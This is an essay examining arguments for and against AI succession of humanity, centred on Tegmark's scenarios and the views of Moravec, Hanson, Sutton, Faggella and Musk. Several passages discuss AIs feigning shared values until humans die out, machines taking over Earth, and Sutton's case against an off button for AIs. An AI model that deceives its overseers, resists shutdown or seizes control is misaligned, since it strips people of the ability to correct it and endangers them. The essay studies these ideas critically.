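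Robin Hanson makes the more literal claim, in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants", not competing aliens. He thinks any instinct to fight them for being strange is an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection favors putting one's descendants ahead of one's own generation. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes this passage and argues that it rests on a basic confusion. The instinct to favor one's children evolved because children carry their parents' genes. AIs carry none, and on Moravec's account the genes lose. Even if selection did favor AIs, that would not be a reason to want them to win, just as selection is not a reason to give up contraception.

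Something doesn't count as our child in the relevant sense merely because it came from us. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes a researcher at a major AI company who was untroubled by the thought that humans might not survive. He said that because AIs had learned from human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on. But engineers could train a paper-clip maximizer on human text too. Tegmark's robotic children have a better claim to be our children because they grow up in human families and adopt their values, provided the adoption is real.

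Other people hope to become the successors themselves. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that the term hides how many people reject separate AI successors but want posthumans who are transformed versions of us to take over. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026), an AI researcher recalls a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told his guests they were the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds. On that account, he expected to live on in a machine himself, which is different from a proud parent's hope for a child.

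Moravec predicted both kinds of successor. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), he suggested that people who wanted to turn themselves into powerful machines should give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth. In space they would meet the automated research divisions of defunct robot companies, and eventually it would no longer matter which of them had once been human. The comparison with parents and children fits neither group well, because the former humans would be continuing their own lives and the other machines would have started as corporate laboratories.

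### Is anyone killed or wronged?

Nobody is murdered in Tegmark's descendants scenario, but he does not say who imposes the one-child policy or what happens to a couple who want two. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the population would fall from eight billion to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The people who first welcomed the robotic children would be deciding for some thirty generations after them, the last of which would have too few people to reverse the decision.

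Tegmark thinks the policy might not be necessary, since birthrates could fall far enough on their own, as in the libertarian utopia. That version of the scenario would be easier to defend because nobody would have stopped people from having children, although those who wanted a human future would still lose it.

Moravec's own forecasts were harsher than "silently fade away". *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile for *Wired*, quotes him saying that the new machines would arrive through the free market, as people bought a housecleaning robot and then a smarter one. But he expected machines evolving in space to eventually want Earth for their own purposes. He did not think humanity would last long after that, and promised only that "the takeover will be swift and painless". When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not love progress, Moravec answered that they would get used to it.

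By Tegmark's definitions, that is a conquest, because buying a robot to clean the house is not consent to a takeover. Moravec refused to call it humanity's demise, because he saw the robots as a continuation of us that would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children does. But children do not normally inherit through a takeover, even a painless one.

Even if the AIs use no force, people may agree to be replaced because they have been deceived. Tegmark worries that the robotic children might only pretend to share our values, and postpone their real goal, such as making paper clips, until we have all died happy. He warns that human affections are easy to hack. He adds that the AIs arguably trick us just by slowing down and simplifying themselves enough to talk to us. This is a weak point, since adults do much the same with toddlers without betraying them. The worry about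 pretense is much more serious, because a patient deceiver would also behave well for a thousand years.

We could not hold the AIs to a promise either. Tegmark compares relying on one to writing a will when no human will be left to enforce it. Moravec offers a partial answer. He expects long-lived superintelligences to value a reputation for decency and to keep a rarely altered constitution of basic principles. An AI that broke its word to the dead might then lose the trust of other AIs. But that would deter it only if the others cared about promises to humans, and they might all have been pretending to care.

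Tegmark also argues that, over billions of years, the descendants scenario differs from conquest only in how the AIs treat the last human generations and what those people believe. The same AIs, with the same goals, could either kill everyone tomorrow or phase humanity out over a thousand years, and the futures that follow could be identical. A thousand years is only a millionth of a billion years. Anyone who favors succession for its cosmic results therefore has to explain why a conquest by the same AIs would not be almost as good.

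Scott Alexander offers one explanation in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams, but he bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. Alexander thinks that basic rights to life, liberty and property outweigh the aliens' other merits, and that if they want to kill us, they are less superior than they suppose. On this view, cruelty to the last humans would be good evidence of how AIs will behave for the next billion years. Kindness would be poor evidence, because they could fake it.

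### Which successors would be worth having?

Alexander does not rule out replacement, and says he would be most willing to accept it from AIs that did not want to replace us by force. He contrasts a future where robots and cyborgs fill the galaxy with art, political squabbles and monuments to the great robots of the past with one where an unconscious paper-clip maximizer erases every trace of us. He expects something in between by default, and how much he would mind depends on which features survive. He wants successors to be conscious, to be distinct individuals, and to care about art, science and philosophy for more than their usefulness. Even a paper-clip maximizer would study physics, but music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and ruthless optimization for some other goal could remove it.

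Alexander also doesn't expect us to avoid the choice by merging with AI. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone. Now the human adds nothing. Alexander suspects that any similar period for AI in general, when humans still contribute, will end before merging becomes possible.

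Tegmark expects critics to say that AIs without consciousness cannot count as descendants. Moravec, who expected robots to become conscious, argued that a robot that gets a negative signal whenever it bumps into things could truthfully report that it doesn't like bumping into things. If it also claimed to be conscious and seemed conscious, he asked, how could we prove that it wasn't? That is a good reason to be kind to the robot, but a poor reason to let the only beings we know to be conscious die out in the hope that the robot is conscious too. Alexander notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them.

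Even conscious successors might not share our values, but Hanson thinks we are wrong to insist that they do. Our human descendants would also drift away from our values, and we do not usually think this entitles us to prevent them from existing. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that most visions of the far future would alarm people if they believed them. People usually dismiss such visions as science fiction, but this became harder once they could talk to ChatGPT. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes Hanson as treating AI doom as part of a broader fear of changing values.

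One objection in the discussion of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* is that Hanson's argument proves too much. If we should relax about AI because human values will drift anyway, we should apparently also be fairly relaxed about being murdered by pointless robots in the next decade. The reply is that Hanson's AIs start out somewhat human-like and keep many aspects of us even after becoming very strange. This answers the objection, but it limits his argument to AIs that start out similar to us, which excludes the paper-clip maximizer.

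The same discussion points out that AI makes all change much faster. When human values drift in the ordinary way, each generation brings up the next and can argue with it for decades. If values changed completely within a few years, hardly anyone would have time to object.

One can also accept Hanson's forecast and draw the opposite conclusion. If our human descendants were going to drift until their world was worthless by our standards, we would have a reason to influence them too. Hanson has a good case that we should judge humans and AIs by the same standard, but that standard need not be permissive.

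The research group Forethought, however, argues that a world in which AI locked in something close to current human values would probably miss out on almost all possible value. It would rather hand decisions to AIs that revise their values through careful philosophy. Successors whose values never drifted might therefore be a disappointment. The kind of drift matters more than the amount, because values that changed through reflection would be easier to welcome than values that changed because the most aggressive AIs won.

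Samuel challenges the idea that our successors could be more valuable than us, asking in Vox, "More valuable to whom?" She argues that value is always value to someone, not value from a cosmic vantage point, and that we are valuable to ourselves. If she is right, no neutral ranking puts an AI civilization above ours, and we have no duty to make way for one or to apologize for wanting to survive. But conscious successors' lives could also be valuable to them, so her argument doesn't show that their future would be worthless.

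Samuel agrees with the successionists that humans will not look the same in a thousand or a million years, but she rejects the idea that we should be content to disappear for the sake of something better. Even if all four premises of Moravec's case were true, it would not follow that no humans should be left, because a galaxy has room for both humans and their successors.

### Zookeeper

Tegmark too finds it a bit sad to have no humans, even with wonderful descendants. He offers the zookeeper scenario as an improvement for people who want to keep some humans no matter what. An all-powerful AI keeps at least a small breeding population as an entertaining curiosity, much as we keep pandas in zoos and vintage computers in museums, and doing so takes very few of its resources. But we design zoos to please human visitors more than pandas, so Tegmark expects the captive humans' lives to be less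 fulfilling than they could be, and in his scenario they feel like zoo animals and occasionally lament their fate.

Humanity could also end up in a zoo because of a well-meant instruction. In this version, engineers design a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy while it improves itself. It confines them to a happiness factory, where it feeds them, keeps them healthy and entertains them with virtual reality and recreational drugs. It uses the rest of Earth and the cosmos for other purposes.

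Tegmark's summary of chapter 5 counts the zookeeper as friendly AI, which is odd if friendly AI has goals aligned with ours. The label makes some sense for the happiness factory, where the AI has kept the goal its makers gave it, though that goal left out most of what they cared about. But the people in the factory are entertained and drugged, so they seem unlikely to lament their fate. The people who do lament it are the ones an AI keeps as a curiosity, and Tegmark never suggests that this AI shares our goals. It is friendly only in that it spares humans because it wants to. The summary contrasts this with the enslaved god, which coexists with us because it has no choice.

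The benevolent dictator's Earth could also be called a zoo, since an AI runs it and watches everyone. Tegmark distinguishes the two using Maslow's pyramid, which ranks human needs from food and safety at the bottom to fulfilment at the top. The dictator provides education and fun, while the zookeeper provides only food, safety and enough variety to make its humans interesting to watch. The arrangements also serve different interests, so the dictator would make a change that left people happier but duller to observe, and a zookeeper that kept them as a curiosity would not. The happiness factory is closer to a dictatorship gone wrong, because it gives people the drugged contentment that the dictator's makers took care to avoid.

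Moravec's happy ending also resembles a zoo. He told Platt that the machines would be interested in us for the same reason we are interested in the origins of life. After taking over Earth, they could re-create our civilization as a simulation, with everyone in it, and use data compression to remove "the redundant stuff that isn't important". They would do it partly because it would take very little of their resources, which is also why Tegmark's zookeeper can keep humans.

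## Tegmark's criticism of those who welcome human replacement

In 2017 Tegmark treated the hope for digital successors as a reasonable opinion. He wrote in chapter 1 that readers should take all three camps seriously, since each includes world-leading experts, and in chapter 5 he presented Moravec's case before his own doubts about it. That September the Guardian headlined an interview with him "Machines taking control doesn't have to be a bad thing", which would be an odd headline for an interview with him now. AI could take control without replacing anyone, so the headline fits the benevolent dictator scenario at least as well as the descendants scenario.

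### From the open letter to the Keating interview

In March 2023 the signatories of his institute's open letter asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They added that unelected tech leaders must not make such decisions. In TIME's interview *Max Tegmark*, from that September, he said that AI's power had grown faster than he expected and regulation more slowly. He chose *Don't Look Up* as the film that best shows where we are headed, with superintelligence as the asteroid. Like the visitors from space he had contrasted with AI in chapter 4, an asteroid is not something people build, but the people in the film have the means to deflect it and fail to use them.

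By June 2025 Tegmark was saying that "we're much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than how to control it, in an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025) quotes. Metacast's *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025) lists the same interview under a title about an "alien species" that would replace us. That October his institute went beyond calling for a pause with its Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably.

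The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026. The institute lists it and a Pro-Human Assembly on its page for the podcast episode *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*. The names show that Tegmark now takes the pro-human side in the argument he watched in Napa Valley.

In October 2026 Tegmark told the science communicator Brian Keating that we should think of superintelligent AI as a new species, not just as a tool. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), he defined a species as something that can retain its complexity and copy itself, and said AI can certainly copy itself. He added that robots more capable than people could clear land, build factories and make more robots. He cited a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which AI agents found one another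 in chats, cooperated, suspected each other of cheating and came into conflict. He asked whether we would still be masters of the Earth once such a species existed and, if not, why we should agree to give up that position.

His definition of a species is almost the same as his definition of life in chapter 1 of *Life 3.0*. Biologists would want more, such as common descent, but his argument only requires that a species can copy itself. In the book, the definition helped make succession look natural, but he now uses it to present machines as competitors.

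Tegmark's forecast seems to have changed more than his values. In 2017 he already found a future without humans a bit sad and wanted safety research. But he was describing twelve futures without saying how likely each was, and it is easier to be even-handed about such scenarios than about something he thinks companies are close to building.

### Sutton and Faggella

Richard Sutton, whom chapter 1 lists among the utopians, still defends succession. In a 2023 talk for a Shanghai conference, he urged people to prepare for it instead of fearing it. He later explained his view to an essayist for the Wall Street Journal, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the article at length. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When the essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity,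 he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He said that most species eventually go extinct and that we may not always be the most interesting part of the universe. He thought our extinction would be OK if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

Parents have no off button for their children, but a grown child who turns violent faces the police and the courts. So Sutton's comparison is a better argument against owning AIs than against having any means to restrain them. The essayist accuses people like Sutton of believing that might makes right, but Sutton's "if" sets a condition about what would make the universe best, which a merely powerful AI might not meet. He does not say who would decide whether an AI met it.

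Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella's definition of a "worthy successor", a mind beyond the human whose abilities and moral worth are so great that "you would gladly prefer" that it, instead of humanity, run the government and decide where life goes next. Faggella thinks creating one should ultimately be the only moral aim of AGI. A paper-clip maximizer would fail his test however capable it was, so he has his own reasons to worry about a careless race. He and Tegmark could agree that a particular AI was unfit to replace us, but they would still disagree about whether a fit one should, and about who the "you" in Faggella's definition refers to.

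### Musk's "biological bootloader"

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer by loading its operating system, and then hands over control. In August 2014, Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped we were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. In April 2025, he wrote that humanity "increasingly appears" to be one, in a post quoted in Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*. On October 5, 2026, he posted that propagating superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

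*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions to Musk's post. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be claiming that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK, in *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), read the post more mildly, as a new version of his old warning from someone still concerned about safety.

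Musk's post describes success without mentioning whether any humans are around to enjoy it, the question he had pressed Page about in 2015. The post does not say that humans should disappear, and its bootloader comparison does not necessarily imply it, since a bootloader usually stays on the computer after it has done its job.

*马斯克最新访谈* (Huxiu 虎嗅网, 2026) gives a Chinese version of a later interview, Musk's October 20 conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson. Musk said that humans cannot feasibly keep lasting control of machines that think far beyond our limits. He expected the machines to treat us like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance. He wants to make AI curious about the universe so that it will value human civilization as a specimen of evolution. The AI in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario keeps humans for much the same reason.

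In December two Chinese outlets summarized Musk's interview with *Tablet* magazine differently. According to Huxiu's second report (虎嗅网, 2026), also titled *马斯克最新访谈*, he thinks we may be only a bootloader but still sides with "team human" and hopes that superintelligence will protect us. Phoenix (凤凰网), in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026), reports that he refuses to reduce humans to a bootloader. In its account, he argues as an engineer that civilization needs us as a safety net because humans have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not.

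These remarks suggest that Musk expects AI succession and would count some versions of it as a success, but does not want humans to go extinct. Marcus was right that Musk foresees machines in the leading role, though the later interviews are evidence against reading the post as a wish to get rid of people. But the safety-net argument would give machines a reason to keep us only until they had proved reliable for a few thousand years.

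### Who agreed to this?

Tegmark objects that a few people are making an irreversible decision for everyone without their consent. The same objection appears in the 2023 letter's complaint about unelected tech leaders and in the 2025 statement, which makes public support one of two conditions for lifting the prohibition.

Few people welcome succession. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the Journal's essayist that he often hears such views when AI researchers get together. He thinks believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". Faggella does not claim popular support either. In September 2025 he held a symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences, where a speaker named Carson suggested that AI could remain just a tool. According to Milled's copy of *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Faggella replied that this was "probably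 the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

Polling supports Tegmark's complaint about the race better than it supports any conclusion about succession. In his institute's October 2025 poll of 2,000 US adults, most respondents wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute released the results while campaigning for a prohibition. The poll asked about development and safety, so someone who would welcome a worthy successor but thinks current methods reckless could have given the same answer as someone who never wants humans to be replaced. No poll comes close to supporting Torres's rhetorical claim that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want digital posthumans to take over.

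Page might answer that a poll of humans leaves out the AIs, who also have a stake in the question. If AIs can have lives worth living, asking only humans whether AIs should be free is like asking only landowners about land reform. This is a fair point about conscious AIs that already exist, but it is much weaker for AIs that nobody has built, because we do not usually think we wrong someone by never creating them.

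Winning a vote would not settle the matter either. If 60% of people chose replacement, the other 40% would lose far more than the losing side in an election normally does, and they could not vote the winners out four years later.

### Horses, ants and data centers

Tegmark's second argument, which he made to Keating, is that a species does badly when it loses control of its fate and comes to depend on another. We keep horses because they are useful or we like them, but we destroy ants that get in our way. He thinks robots that ran the Earth without any influence from us would soon find us annoying.

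Suppose robots decided to cover California with data centers and wanted to demolish people's houses. If the residents tried to stop them, the robots could treat the residents as an obstacle, kill them, and call it self-defense, even though no robot started out wanting to kill anyone.

The horses support his argument better than the ants do, because horses declined once they stopped being useful, even though people liked them. Tegmark notes in chapter 3 that the number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, as engines took over their work. Dogs are a harder case for him, because they depend on us completely and vastly outnumber wolves. He could reply that we decide which dogs breed, and that few people would want a dog's life for their grandchildren, but then his objection would be to losing freedom, not to dying out.

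A supporter of the benevolent dictator scenario would object that nobody designed humans to care about ants, whereas we would be designing the AI. Tegmark is skeptical of people who say that humans will always stay in charge, because they never explain how we would control billions of machines that are smarter and faster than us and share what they learn almost instantly. That is a good reply to anyone who plans to keep AI under human control, but a weaker one to someone who plans to give AI the right goals and then give up control, since that person needs to be right only about the goals. Against that plan, Tegmark has to rely on his worry in chapter 5 that the AI might only be pretending to share those goals.

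### Prohibition without a police state

Tegmark also rejects the view that these arguments come too late because nobody can stop AI. He told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that AI companies' lobbyists promote this belief, and called it "the number one psy-op trick in the book". TheBlaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* reports his counterexample, human cloning. It is technically feasible, but people around the world feared losing control over our species, and "it became so stigmatized it just didn't happen". In his interview with Isaacson, Musk said that no individual can halt the global race, so he would rather take part and try to steer it. He may be right about individuals, but that doesn't rule out governments stopping the race together.

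David Shapiro, who used to believe that AI would succeed us, also denies that replacement is inevitable. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), he agrees that machines will surpass us in nearly everything, but argues that people want to go on existing and that nobody will invest in a replacement for humanity. He admits that replacement might happen by accident, one compromise at a time. This greatly weakens his point about investors, because people could fund their replacement without intending to, as Moravec's buyers did when they wanted a robot to clean the house.

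In Life 3.0, Tegmark himself gave a reason to think that stopping is nearly impossible. He argued in chapter 5 that a global totalitarian state is the only viable way to make the world broadly relinquish technology, because if only some countries give up a powerful technology, the others will grow rich and strong enough to take over. His example was the First Opium War, in which Britain defeated China. China had invented gunpowder but had not developed firearms as aggressively as the Europeans. Tegmark now wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, though he does not call for a totalitarian state to enforce it.

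Cloning does not resolve this. Unlike AI or firearms, it gives a country no military or economic advantage for decades, if ever, so other countries lose nothing by abstaining.

Tegmark gives a better answer in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay against racing China to AGI. He defines tool AI as AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals, and he thinks it can provide almost everything people are excited about. A country that banned only uncontrollable AI would therefore give up very little. The Opium War argument also assumes that the side with the new weapon controls it. If nobody can control superintelligence, a government that builds it first loses power along with everyone else, so both the United States and China have a selfish reason to restrain their own companies.

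This makes his two positions consistent. He can still believe that giving up technology broadly would take a police state, while arguing that giving up one self-defeating product would not. But this works only if governments share his view of the danger. A leader who thought his own engineers had solved the control problem would still be tempted by the enormous prize. Tools can also become more autonomous gradually, which makes it hard to say when a company has broken the law.

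The prohibition would be easiest to enforce while training the strongest models takes huge data centers, which inspectors can find. If better methods let a small group train such models on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch many more people, and the prohibition would start to resemble the 1984 scenario.

The length of the prohibition also matters. Torres quotes Scott Alexander's warning, in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Tegmark's prohibition is conditional, so the warning does not apply to it directly, but it would if scientists never reached a consensus. That is possible, because every unconvinced expert would help to keep the ban in place.

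### Is Tegmark a successionist by another name?

Torres's complaint that the word "successionist" hides people who want to become posthuman themselves could apply to Tegmark. Torres describes a two-step program of creating or becoming a posthuman species and then letting it replace humanity. People with a "coexistence view" accept only the first step. Torres thinks they are fooling themselves, because posthumans would have no reason to keep us around if we were useless and in the way. Tegmark makes nearly the same argument with his ants.

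People who campaign against superintelligence can face the same charge. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres criticizes a book that urges an end to the superintelligence race, saying the people who wrote it don't really care whether our species dies out. Torres distinguishes *terminal* extinction, in which our species dies out, from *final* extinction, in which it also leaves no successors, and argues that many people who say they oppose human extinction oppose only the final kind.

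*Life 3.0* gives Torres some support, since people who redesigned their own brains and bodies would share in what Tegmark calls life's "final upgrade". Shapiro credits the book with the best statement of the idea that we are a stepping stone in the evolution of life. He misreads it if he means that Tegmark endorsed that idea, but it is unsurprising that readers look forward to the next version of life when Tegmark ranks humans at 2.0.

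The objection fits his recent statements less well. He told Beck approvingly that the world had rejected cloning for fear of "messing with ourselves", and TheBlaze presents cyborgs and superintelligence as things people might come to reject in the same way. Someone who wanted humans to become posthuman would be unlikely to cite that rejection as a model. But his 2025 statement leaves the question open, because it would allow superintelligence once scientists thought it controllable and the public strongly supported it. Both conditions could hold in a society that wanted to upload itself and leave biology behind.
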